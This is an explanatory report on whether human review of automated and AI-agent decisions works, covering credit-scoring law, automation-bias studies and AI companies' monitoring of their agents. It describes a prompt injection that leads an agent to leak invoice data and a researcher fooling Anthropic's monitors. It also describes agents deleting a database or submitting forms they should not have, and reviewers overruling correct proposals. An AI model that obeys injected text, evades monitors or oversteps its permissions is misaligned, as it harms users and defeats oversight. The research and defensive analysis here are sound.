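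The biggest omission is time. The loan officer handles 80 files in an eight-hour day. If the bank raised that to 960, she would have 30 seconds for each, with the same training, formal authority and access to the files. California's second requirement gives a regulator a good basis for arguing that nobody can analyse an application in 30 seconds. The regulator would first need to find out how long she spends on each file, so a bank that wants to prove its reviews are real should record the time.

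The rules address the reviewer's independence even less. The bank employs the officer, and it may set her targets or ask her to justify every loan that goes bad but never a mistaken refusal. She then has formal authority but good reasons not to use it. Even the biometric rule requires only separate checks, which two colleagues with the same manager could carry out.

### Lena's refusal under the four tests

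In the EU, Lena has a strong argument that the agency made an automated decision when it produced her score, because the bank almost always follows the agency's scores. The agency would then need one of the three exceptions. It is less clear whether the bank also made an automated decision. The officer had training, relevant information and authority, but the bank would have to show that she used them, and her record of following low scores would count against the bank.

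The UK test probably favours the bank if the officer really weighed Lena's income and rent. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it. The ICO could still reach a similar result because its draft, according to Wiggin, gives "decision" a broad meaning. If the officer's involvement was not meaningful, Lena is entitled to the UK safeguards but generally cannot object to the automation itself.

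The officer would count as human involvement under California's definition if she analysed the file, even though the score dominated the result. A Californian bank might not need this argument, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the personal data that federal financial privacy law covers. Federal credit law separately entitles applicants to the reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

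Once the AI Act's duties begin, they would apply to the scoring system however carefully the officer worked. The bank would have to show that she was competent and properly supported. The bank could let the software refuse loans without her approving each one, as long as people could oversee the system effectively and the bank complied with the GDPR.

Suppose the bank had shown the officer only the score and required her to refuse anyone below 45. The refusal would count as automated under the European, British and Californian tests because she had no power to decide otherwise. The tests therefore give the same result for sham review, but they differ when an honest reviewer relies heavily on a machine.

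### Review before a decision and review after a complaint

Review before a decision can prevent the harm. It also protects people who would never complain, perhaps because they don't know a machine was involved or assume it was right. Suppose a bank would wrongly refuse 1,000 people a year. If officers checked each file first and caught 30% of the mistakes, they would help 300 people. If the bank waited for complaints instead, and 5% of the 1,000 complained and reviewers corrected 80% of those cases, they would help 40. To help 300 people this way, 375 would have to complain.

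These figures are invented, and the comparison leaves out the information a complaint adds. More time with Lena's file would not have helped the officer find the mistake, because nothing in it showed that the debt belonged to someone else, but Lena would know at once. Review after a complaint protects her chance to be heard and can correct errors that only the person affected can identify.

Under the GDPR, someone subject to an automated decision based on a contract or consent can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The UK safeguards are similar. In California, a business doesn't have to let people opt out of an automated decision if it offers an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn it.

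These rights generally apply only if no person was meaningfully involved at the start. Because the officer spent six minutes on her case, Lena may lose the right to a hearing where she could have cleared up the mistake. She can still use ordinary data protection rights to see her records and have them corrected, but the bank does not have to reconsider the loan even if it corrects them.

### Can a reviewer take a decision outside the rules without improving it?

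A company can hire a reviewer who meets the legal test but rarely changes a result. It then avoids the rules on automated decisions, and the people affected get much the same decisions with fewer rights. This can happen even when the company is honest, since a diligent officer would still have refused Lena.

The guidelines on Article 22 address token reviewers, and the SCHUFA ruling goes further by examining the score itself. If a bank relies strongly on an agency's score, the agency remains subject to the rules even when the bank's employees are involved in the decision. The UK requirement to consider profiling has a similar but weaker effect, because profiling is only one factor. California's three requirements rule out a reviewer who automatically approves the output, but they do not require the business to show that the reviewer improves anything. A business that decides it meets them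 has no duty under those rules to tell the applicant that it used a score, so she may never learn that there is anything to challenge.

The AI Act largely avoids the problem, because adding a reviewer does not exempt a credit-scoring system from the high-risk rules. Canada's directive on automated decisions works the same way. But the AI Act does not give Lena a general right to have a person reconsider her case. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, also complains that nobody explains exactly how to provide the required overseer or enforce the requirement. That complaint is somewhat unfair, because Article 14 lists specific abilities the overseer needs, but it is reasonable on caseloads, which the article does not mention.

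A good argument for exempting decisions with real human review is that a bank has less reason to pay for loan officers if it faces the same rules without them. But the exemption creates this incentive only if regulators check how reviewers behave, and the ICO's evidence of inconsistent practice suggests that many organisations have not yet settled on a standard.

A better division would tie basic rights to the use of the score, and let the quality of human review affect only whether the bank needs special permission to automate. Anyone refused a loan largely because of a score should be told that the lender used it, given the main reasons, and allowed to correct mistakes and have the lender look again. These rights would have given Lena a way to tell the bank about her namesake. They would place some burden on lenders that already review applications carefully, as the critic of California's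 draft feared, but limiting them to significant decisions would spare most everyday software.

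## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Lena's loan officer had training, information and authority, but still refused a loan because of someone else's debt. None of the applicable laws requires the bank to show that its reviewers catch errors. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people usually can't do what such laws require of them.

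Green examined 41 documents on government algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some stress that officials may depart from its output, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that a person can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green concludes that most research on how people use algorithms contradicts this assumption.

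The second flaw follows from the first. An agency can adopt an unreliable tool by promising that a caseworker will have the final say, which makes the tool look safe without improving it. If the tool then harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the caseworker.

Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in a decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would have to publish this justification and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Green thinks an agency should not use a tool that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer.

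Requiring evidence is easier to defend than requiring a public vote. An agency can measure how its staff perform with and without a tool, but it is less clear who would vote on a program that sorts housing applications, or how many such votes people would turn out for. The evidence should also compare realistic alternatives, since a tool can reduce wrongful refusals overall even if officials rarely catch its mistakes.

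### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) found both among students in a simple flight simulation. When the automated aid failed to announce an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases.

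Experienced reviewers miss fewer of the machine's mistakes than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the X-rays correctly when the supposed AI rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

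People also reject good advice. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people were less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. The rejection can be selective. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where a moderate risk score came with a recommendation not to require money bail. Judges overrode that recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

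A reviewer who often disagrees with the machine is therefore not necessarily a good one. Suppose the refund agent decides 95 cases out of 100 correctly. A clerk who overturns four of its five mistakes, but also six of its correct decisions, reduces the number of correct decisions to 93. The review could still be worthwhile if the four mistakes would have cost the retailer more than the six new ones. The retailer can find out only by checking both the decisions the clerk changed and the ones the clerk left alone.

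### Approving an agent's actions one by one

Most of this research concerns people who receive a prediction or a recommendation, but an AI agent asks for permission to act, often many times in one task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three ways of handling these requests with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

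One group of 34 people approved or denied each of the assistant's actions. All 34 came from the initial sample, which Yan had randomly assigned to groups. They approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. Thirty of those approvals were for one innocuous action, phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, the rate is 32%.

For a second group of 44 users, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user for approval. The model referred all seven overreaching actions, but this stopped only about half of the overreach because users approved those actions 46% of the time.

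The third group of 35 people wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose whether the assistant could always go ahead, had to ask first or could never do it. On the main outcome, which Yan had registered in advance, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between this group and the second was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had also predicted that the rules would save time and match people's earlier preferences better than the AI model did, but neither prediction held.

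The rules were weak because people avoided committing themselves, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. A rule of "never" for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions without stopping any useful work, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

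Not every approval in this study was a mistake, because a traveller who is offered a lounge pass is entitled to buy it, whereas a finance clerk is not free to spend the retailer's money as they like. The participants also had nothing at stake, since the day was fictional and took about 11 minutes. Even so, people in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so an organisation cannot rely on its reviewers' own sense of control.

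### What the approval screen shows

Sometimes a reviewer approves a harmful action because nothing on the screen reveals the harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

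Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, which gave 960 decisions.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
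| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around what the action would bring about | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The fourth screen linked the relevant steps in one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. It left the reviewer to judge whether the user had allowed this. The improvement over the log is uncertain. After adjustment, reviewers approved harmful requests 7.9 percentage points less often, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. Giving reviewers the evidence at all produced a larger drop in approvals of harmful requests, from 55.0% to 32.5%, but more than doubled the time they took.

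These results probably overstate how well reviewers perform, because in most workplaces far fewer than half of all requests are harmful, and people miss rare things more often. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

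When harmful requests are rare, careful reviewers also refuse far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful, and reviewers perform as they did with the fourth screen. They would stop seven or eight of the 10 and refuse about 140 of the 990 legitimate requests. Staff whose work was repeatedly interrupted for no good reason would complain, and reviewers would have a strong incentive to approve more requests.

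One partial remedy is to leave fewer decisions to the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues also ran the software behind their fourth screen as an automatic gate, which blocked any action that it classified as a violation or could not assess. In 120 runs containing an attack, one agent carried out the harmful action 52 times without the gate and six times with it. Of 120 harmless tasks, the agent completed 104 without the gate and 100 with it. The gate blocked much more legitimate work when part of the record of the agent's steps was missing.

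### Careful people who approve without looking

Software developers face approval requests every day, and many know the risks well. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use AI coding agents how often they approve seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one type.

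Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewing code and reviewing actions protect against different harms. An agent can delete a database, as one did at PocketOS, and still write a correct program that shows no sign of the deletion.

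Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents also reported less careful review. Of these developers, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of no such problem. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review, for six of the seven types.

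For four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to personal data, developers who inspected diffs (the line-by-line display of what an agent has changed) less often approved requests without checking them. A diff gives the reviewer something concrete to check, but the survey can't show that reading diffs causes caution, since cautious people may simply read more diffs. The survey also relies on self-reports, and some developers may not want to admit to approving things unread.

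### Influence that begins before the review

In all these cases the reviewer could at least see a separate request and refuse it. But an expert who works alongside an agent for an hour may absorb its view before being asked to approve anything. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the important decisions.

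In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Each specialist spent about an hour working with Anthropic's agent Claude Code to estimate how much an advice programme had helped farms in a fictional cooperative, and then had to recommend expanding the programme or ending it (Cornelißen, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

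The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible options, such as two measures of productivity. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour in each case. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The specialists, who did not know about the coin flips, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

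The 86% measures how often a random lean decided a question that the specialist was there to answer. It is not an error rate, because neither option was wrong. The lean that the agent was given for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues label exploratory, the four earlier leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent can apparently influence a conclusion through the steps that lead to it, even if the expert resists direct advice about the conclusion.

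The specialists rarely acknowledged this influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. According to Cornelißen, in 39% of the decisions they neither stated a position nor asked about alternatives. When they had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they adopted the agent's position in 60% of cases.

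Herdağdelen and colleagues used one invented dataset, and the specialists knew the methods but not farming. Cornelißen adds that the team registered its analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Even so, the coin flips make a gap as large as 86% against 50% hard to explain away. The instruction to take a side is less artificial than it sounds, because an agent given no such instruction chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If thousands of analysts use that agent, they may all lean the same way without noticing.

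A later reviewer checking such an analysis for errors would find none. The expert's signature would normally count as evidence of independent judgment, but here it would mostly show that the expert found the agent's choices reasonable.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers an explanation for this pattern that long predates AI agents. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) places this work in delegation theory, which studies how authority passes between parties with different information and conflicting goals.

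In their model, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior can accept or reject it. The superior learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and then chooses the best one. The subordinate learns enough with probability e. A superior who knows nothing will still accept an informed subordinate's proposal, provided their interests overlap enough, because picking a project blindly would be worse. The subordinate therefore decides in effect whenever the superior is uninformed and the subordinate is informed, which has the probability

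(1 − E) × e.

Suppose a finance clerk has time to understand one refund in ten (E = 0.1), and the agent has the relevant facts in nine cases out of ten (e = 0.9). The clerk then decides 10% of refunds, the agent in effect decides 81% (0.9 × 0.9), and neither has the facts in the remaining 9%. The retailer's records would show that the clerk approved every refund.

The model also explains why reviewers stop studying cases. Let B be what the superior gains from the best choice, and let α be the probability that the subordinate's preferred project is also the best one for the superior. A superior who studies the case gains B. One who approves unread can expect α × e × B. Studying is therefore worth only

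B × (1 − αe).

If e is 0.9 and α is 0.95, that comes to about 0.15 × B, so the clerk has roughly one-seventh as much reason to read the file as they would without the agent. That reason shrinks further as the agent improves. On this account, clerks can rubber-stamp decisions without being lazy, and telling them to pay attention won't change the calculation, but giving them more time or making the evidence easier to read will, because both reduce the burden of studying the file.

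Aghion and Tirole also point out that subordinates put less effort into finding good projects if their superiors often overrule them. Overruling software does not reduce its effort, so a retailer has one less reason to limit review. However, the model is too optimistic in assuming that superiors know when they are uninformed. Many of the specialists in Anthropic's trial thought they had made the decisions themselves.

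### Cigna's claim reviews

An institution can also set E close to zero by design. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) investigated the American health insurer Cigna for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna's software compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that the company would cover for it. If they did not match, the software passed the claim to a company doctor to reject, and doctors could sign off rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. Company documents showed that over two months in 2022, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

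Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system does not use AI and speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures by checking whether doctors submitted the right codes. It added that the review takes place after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care.

The reply has some merit, because a doctor may have little to add when a claim fails only because its code is not on a published list. But then the software is making the decision, and the company should say so rather than present it as a doctor's judgment. Patients who have already had the treatment may have to pay the bill. In many American states, insurers need a doctor to review a claim before they reject it on medical grounds. In 1.2 seconds, a doctor cannot read a patient's name and diagnosis, let alone a file.

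### Why sharing the work can succeed where a veto fails

A Swedish trial had much better results from combining people with software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women who had breast screening. For half of them, chosen at random, two radiologists read each X-ray without AI, the standard method. For the other half, AI software scored each X-ray for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk X-rays and two read the high-risk ones.

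Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, without causing more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, ecancer reported in January 2026.

The radiologists in this trial read every X-ray themselves, rather than approving or rejecting a finished diagnosis. The software helped them decide where to look and which X-rays needed a second reader. This matters because a reviewer who can only confirm or dismiss the software's findings can remove its false alarms but can't find the cancers it missed. Suppose the software and a radiologist each miss one cancer in four, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can flag a cancer, together they miss only one in 16. If the radiologist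 sees only the X-rays that the software has flagged, together they miss at least one in four, because nobody looks at the rest.

The retailer's clerk has the same limitation. If the agent passes on only the refunds it recommends, the clerk can stop a bad payment but will never see the requests that the agent wrongly refused.

The trial compared two whole ways of organising the work, so it does not show that radiologists reliably correct the software. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how far a wrong suggestion can mislead radiologists. Mistakes by radiologists and software are also related, because a faint tumour is hard for both to see, and a radiologist who sees the software's marks is no longer judging independently. Screening has another advantage that few offices share, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent later and hospitals can then learn which readings were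 wrong. A benefits office seldom hears from a person who believed a wrongful refusal and gave up.

People and machines can also share work successfully outside medicine. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's agent for sorting emails that employees report as possible scams. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as a control group, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. Both the agent's ordering of the queue and its explanations contributed. The division of labour resembled the Swedish one, in that the agent directed the analysts' attention but they still judged the emails. Microsoft was testing its own product, so an outside replication would be valuable.

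### Conditions that help reviewers

Reviewers do better when they can see what the machine has done and what it was supposed to do. The best evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, whose reviewers approved far fewer harmful requests once they could see the user's original instruction beside the agent's earlier steps. For a refund above $500, the clerk's screen should therefore show the amount, the order, the customer's message and the rule that applies. The clerk also needs time to read them, so a company that doubles the information without reducing the caseload will gain very little.

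It probably also helps if reviewers form a view before they consult the AI. Cornelißen suggests that experts note which way they lean before they prompt an agent, and ask it for the best argument on the other side. Nobody tested these remedies in Anthropic's trial, but a related experiment supports them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people followed wrong AI suggestions less often when the interface made them think before accepting one, for example by asking for their own answer first. People liked these interfaces least, so a company that chooses its review software by staff satisfaction may choose a less effective one.

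Skill matters mainly because skilled people work differently. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, and they finished less of the test. With only 20 people, the result is only suggestive, but it implies that rewarding reviewers for the number of cases they close will discourage the habits that catch mistakes.

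Reviewers should be able to do more than veto a decision. A clerk who can also open a refused case, change the amount or ask the customer a question can correct errors that approving or vetoing would not fix. Clear violations are better blocked by software, as Hossain and colleagues' gate did, so that reviewers can focus on cases where the evidence is incomplete or the rules conflict.

Each of these results comes from a particular task, so an institution still has to test its own reviewers, as Green proposes. It can do this by planting errors. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine, which measures how many they find and gets them used to seeing threats more often. The retailer could add 60 wrong refunds to the clerk's queue over several months, with the payments disabled. If the clerk stopped 45, the catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence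 interval of roughly 63% to 84%. A clerk who stopped only five would be giving the retailer almost no protection, whatever the approval records showed. The retailer should also count how many correct refunds the clerk blocked.

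## What should people review when agents act faster than people can read?

The retailer's clerk can open every refund in the queue, but staff at the companies that build AI agents can't review all of their agents' work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff at these companies have to choose what to read, and other organisations may soon have to as well.

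### Handing over work, review and decisions

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe how AI companies are passing the development of AI to their own agents. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models and the software that monitors them. They divide the handoff into three parts:

- Work: agents write code, prepare training data and grade other models during training.
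- Review: agents check the quality of other agents' work and watch it for harmful behaviour.
- Decisions: agents choose what to research and approve major steps, such as a large training run or the release of a model.

People have handed nearly all of the work to agents. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase, and about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Claude also "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad request while people supervise, correct and approve. People are also well into handing over review, but they still make most of the high-level decisions.

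When agents do more work, people have more to review, so they let agents review it too. Whoever makes the final decision then depends on what agents report about other agents.

Speed adds to the pressure to drop human review. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so without the waiting they would finish in about a fifth of the time. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit how fast the whole can go. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A company that keeps human review therefore gives up more speed each time its agents improve, and it may fear that a competitor will drop the review first.

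### How much people actually review

Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's published figures that the company escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs for review, or between one run in 100,000 and one in 10,000. OpenAI says it monitors its most advanced models in "most" of the settings where it deploys them, so some activity may not be monitored at all.

Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform. Automated monitors there flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every 1,000. A transcript records what an agent did in a session. Software then filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, and people review about 50 of them, or roughly one in 2,000. The flag rate implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people review at most one in a million.

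The two companies count different things, so these figures can't show which one reviews more carefully. Both figures cover only dedicated safety review and leave out engineers who review an agent's work by reading the code it has written. Most transcripts record harmless work, such as fixing a failed test, so reviewing a low percentage is not negligent in itself. But safety then depends heavily on how the company selects the few cases that people see.

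### What 50 checks can find

Suppose an incident produces 5,000 flags and a person has to review each one. At 50 a week, this takes

5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 weeks.

The company could speed up the reviews in an emergency by assigning more people. If each review takes half an hour, 5,000 reviews take 2,500 hours, or one 40-hour week for 63 people. The reviewers would need to understand the agents' work, and few companies can spare 63 people who do.

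The flags might never form a queue. People at Anthropic already leave about 99,950 flagged transcripts a week unread, so another 5,000 would add only 5%. The same software would filter and summarise them, and a serious incident could disappear at that stage without a visible backlog.

Random checks have a different weakness. Suppose one action in 1,000 is faulty and the reviewer recognises every fault. The chance that *n* random checks find at least one fault is

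1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance is about 5% with 50 checks and about 95% with 3,000. These figures are almost the same whether the agent has taken 100,000 actions or 100 million, so random audits are practical for very busy agents. If the retailer's clerk needs two minutes for each refund, 3,000 checks take 100 hours. A clerk who recognises only three in four faults would need about 4,000 checks for the same 95% chance.

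An audit of this kind estimates how often the agent goes wrong, but it leaves most faults uncorrected. A million actions would include about 1,000 faulty ones, and 3,000 checks would find about three of them. An audit will usually miss very rare events. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts to identify four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet. A random sample of 3,000 would probably have missed all four tests unless they accounted for more than 100,000 of the transcripts.

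The 5% figure doesn't apply to the 50 transcripts that people review at Anthropic each week, because they aren't a random sample: monitors flagged them as suspicious, so they are much more likely to contain a fault. Flagged transcripts reveal almost nothing about the faults that monitors miss, so a company also has to review a random sample of the unflagged ones. Using 10 of the 50 weekly reviews for this would give 520 random checks a year and about a 41% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in 1,000 transcripts.

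### Approving only what can't be undone

People can also save their approval for actions that nobody can reverse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends checkpoints when a consequential action would be hard to undo, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the user. An agent could then read and edit a draft contract freely, but would have to ask before sending it.

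This approach needs a reliable way to identify irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a group of incidents in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Submitting a form can look like any other click, so a rule that flags commands such as "delete" would miss it. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact from the incidents it identified, but submitting a form can also cancel someone's insurance. The issuer should therefore classify actions by their effect on the outside world.

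Small actions can also add up. The retailer could probably recover one mistaken $40 refund, but it would struggle to recover 5,000 of them from 5,000 customers. Setting a limit on total refunds in the authority grant deals with this better than approving each refund.

Outsiders can rarely tell where a company has put its checkpoints. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Thirty-seven clearly showed how the system records or monitors actions, but only six clearly showed where the checkpoints are, and two showed how to recover from a mistake. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so a poor choice of sources probably doesn't explain the gap, though companies may have controls they don't describe in public.

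### Letting software read first

The strongest case for automated review is that nothing else can cover the volume. A person reading one transcript a minute would need about 4,000 working years to read Anthropic's 481 million transcripts. Software can also respond within minutes and does not get tired.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of automated first review at Anthropic. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to report whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

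With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate. It has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. However, it looks for harmful requests from users, so these results do not show how well a model would report its own faults as an agent. The 78% also measures agreement between two AI systems, so harms that both miss do not lower it. Even a 1% false-positive rate would produce 500,000 false alarms among 50 million harmless transcripts, so people would still depend on the software to rank the flagged transcripts.

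The main objection to automated review is that the reviewer may miss the same errors as the agent. As with the radiologists and their software, a second check adds less when its mistakes are related to those of the first. If a monitor misses 100 faulty actions, a copy of it will miss the same 100. Different models may also make similar mistakes because they are often trained on similar data. A company can reduce the overlap by using another developer's model as the reviewer and adding simple rules that don't rely on a model.

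A capable agent might also evade its monitor deliberately. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, sent a researcher to work inside Anthropic for several weeks and test its monitors. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still thought current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

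That reassurance holds only while models write out their plans where a monitor can read them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that several other properties helpful to monitors are weakening. A company that relies on automated review should therefore retest that review with each new model.

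Some failures are much simpler. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, while about 50,000 people generated 133 million exchanges. More accurate filters would not have helped, but the company could have found the gap by regularly sending a harmless test case through every platform and checking that the filters responded.

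### When an automated reviewer may overrule an agent

A company also has to decide how much power to give an automated reviewer. Ali (2026) tested this in *Who May Overrule the Agent* with two small open models. In each task, a model reviewed an agent's proposal to choose one of seven options. The best option helped the group most while respecting a limit that protected one member. When the reviewer could overrule freely, it replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. Both models did this equally often.

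Ali then let the reviewer overrule a proposal only if it could show that the proposal broke the limit and that its own choice did not, and software checked the evidence. None of the 96 correct proposals was overruled, and the reviewers replaced just as many of the rule-breaking proposals with the best option as before. But in a second set of tasks, about public projects, the restriction prevented many improvements to proposals that were allowed but not the best available.

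Larger models would probably overturn fewer correct decisions, so the design matters more than the numbers. The retailer could let a reviewing agent hold any refund for a person to look at, but let it change the outcome only when it can identify a rule violation that ordinary software can check. The retailer would then have to monitor the number of holds, because an overcautious agent could send the clerk hundreds of valid refunds a day.

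### Rules in advance and slower agents

People can also exercise judgment before the agent starts, by writing rules that software applies to every case. This works best when software can check the result completely. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the agents' text full-time. Nobody had to read it to trust the proof, because software had verified the result. People only had to check that the software was verifying the right mathematical statement.

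Most office decisions have no such test. The retailer's software can confirm that an order exists and that the returns period is still open, but it can't prove that a vase arrived broken. Rules also cover only what someone thought of, and people tend to write weak ones, as Yan's experiment on permission policies showed. One bad rule can produce thousands of bad decisions before anyone notices, so a new rule needs the same trial on past cases as a new version of the model.

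Another remedy is to let agents work at full speed but delay the effects of their decisions. Slowing all their work until people can keep up would lose much of the benefit of using them. The refund agent could decide at once, but the payment system could hold the money for four hours, during which a monitor or a clerk could cancel the payment. The delay must be longer than the company takes to respond, and it works only for actions that pass through a queue the company controls, such as payments, outgoing emails and software releases.

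A combination of these remedies is probably best for the retailer. Software would enforce the limits and hold the payments, the clerk would approve refunds above $500, and someone would audit a random sample of the rest. An AI company has a harder problem, because its agents write the software that future controls depend on, and a fault in that software may not show up for months.

### Planting flaws to test the reviewers

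Pistillo and colleagues propose several ways to measure whether review is working. They want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US government body, to turn them into a reporting standard. Each company currently chooses what to publish and how to measure it.

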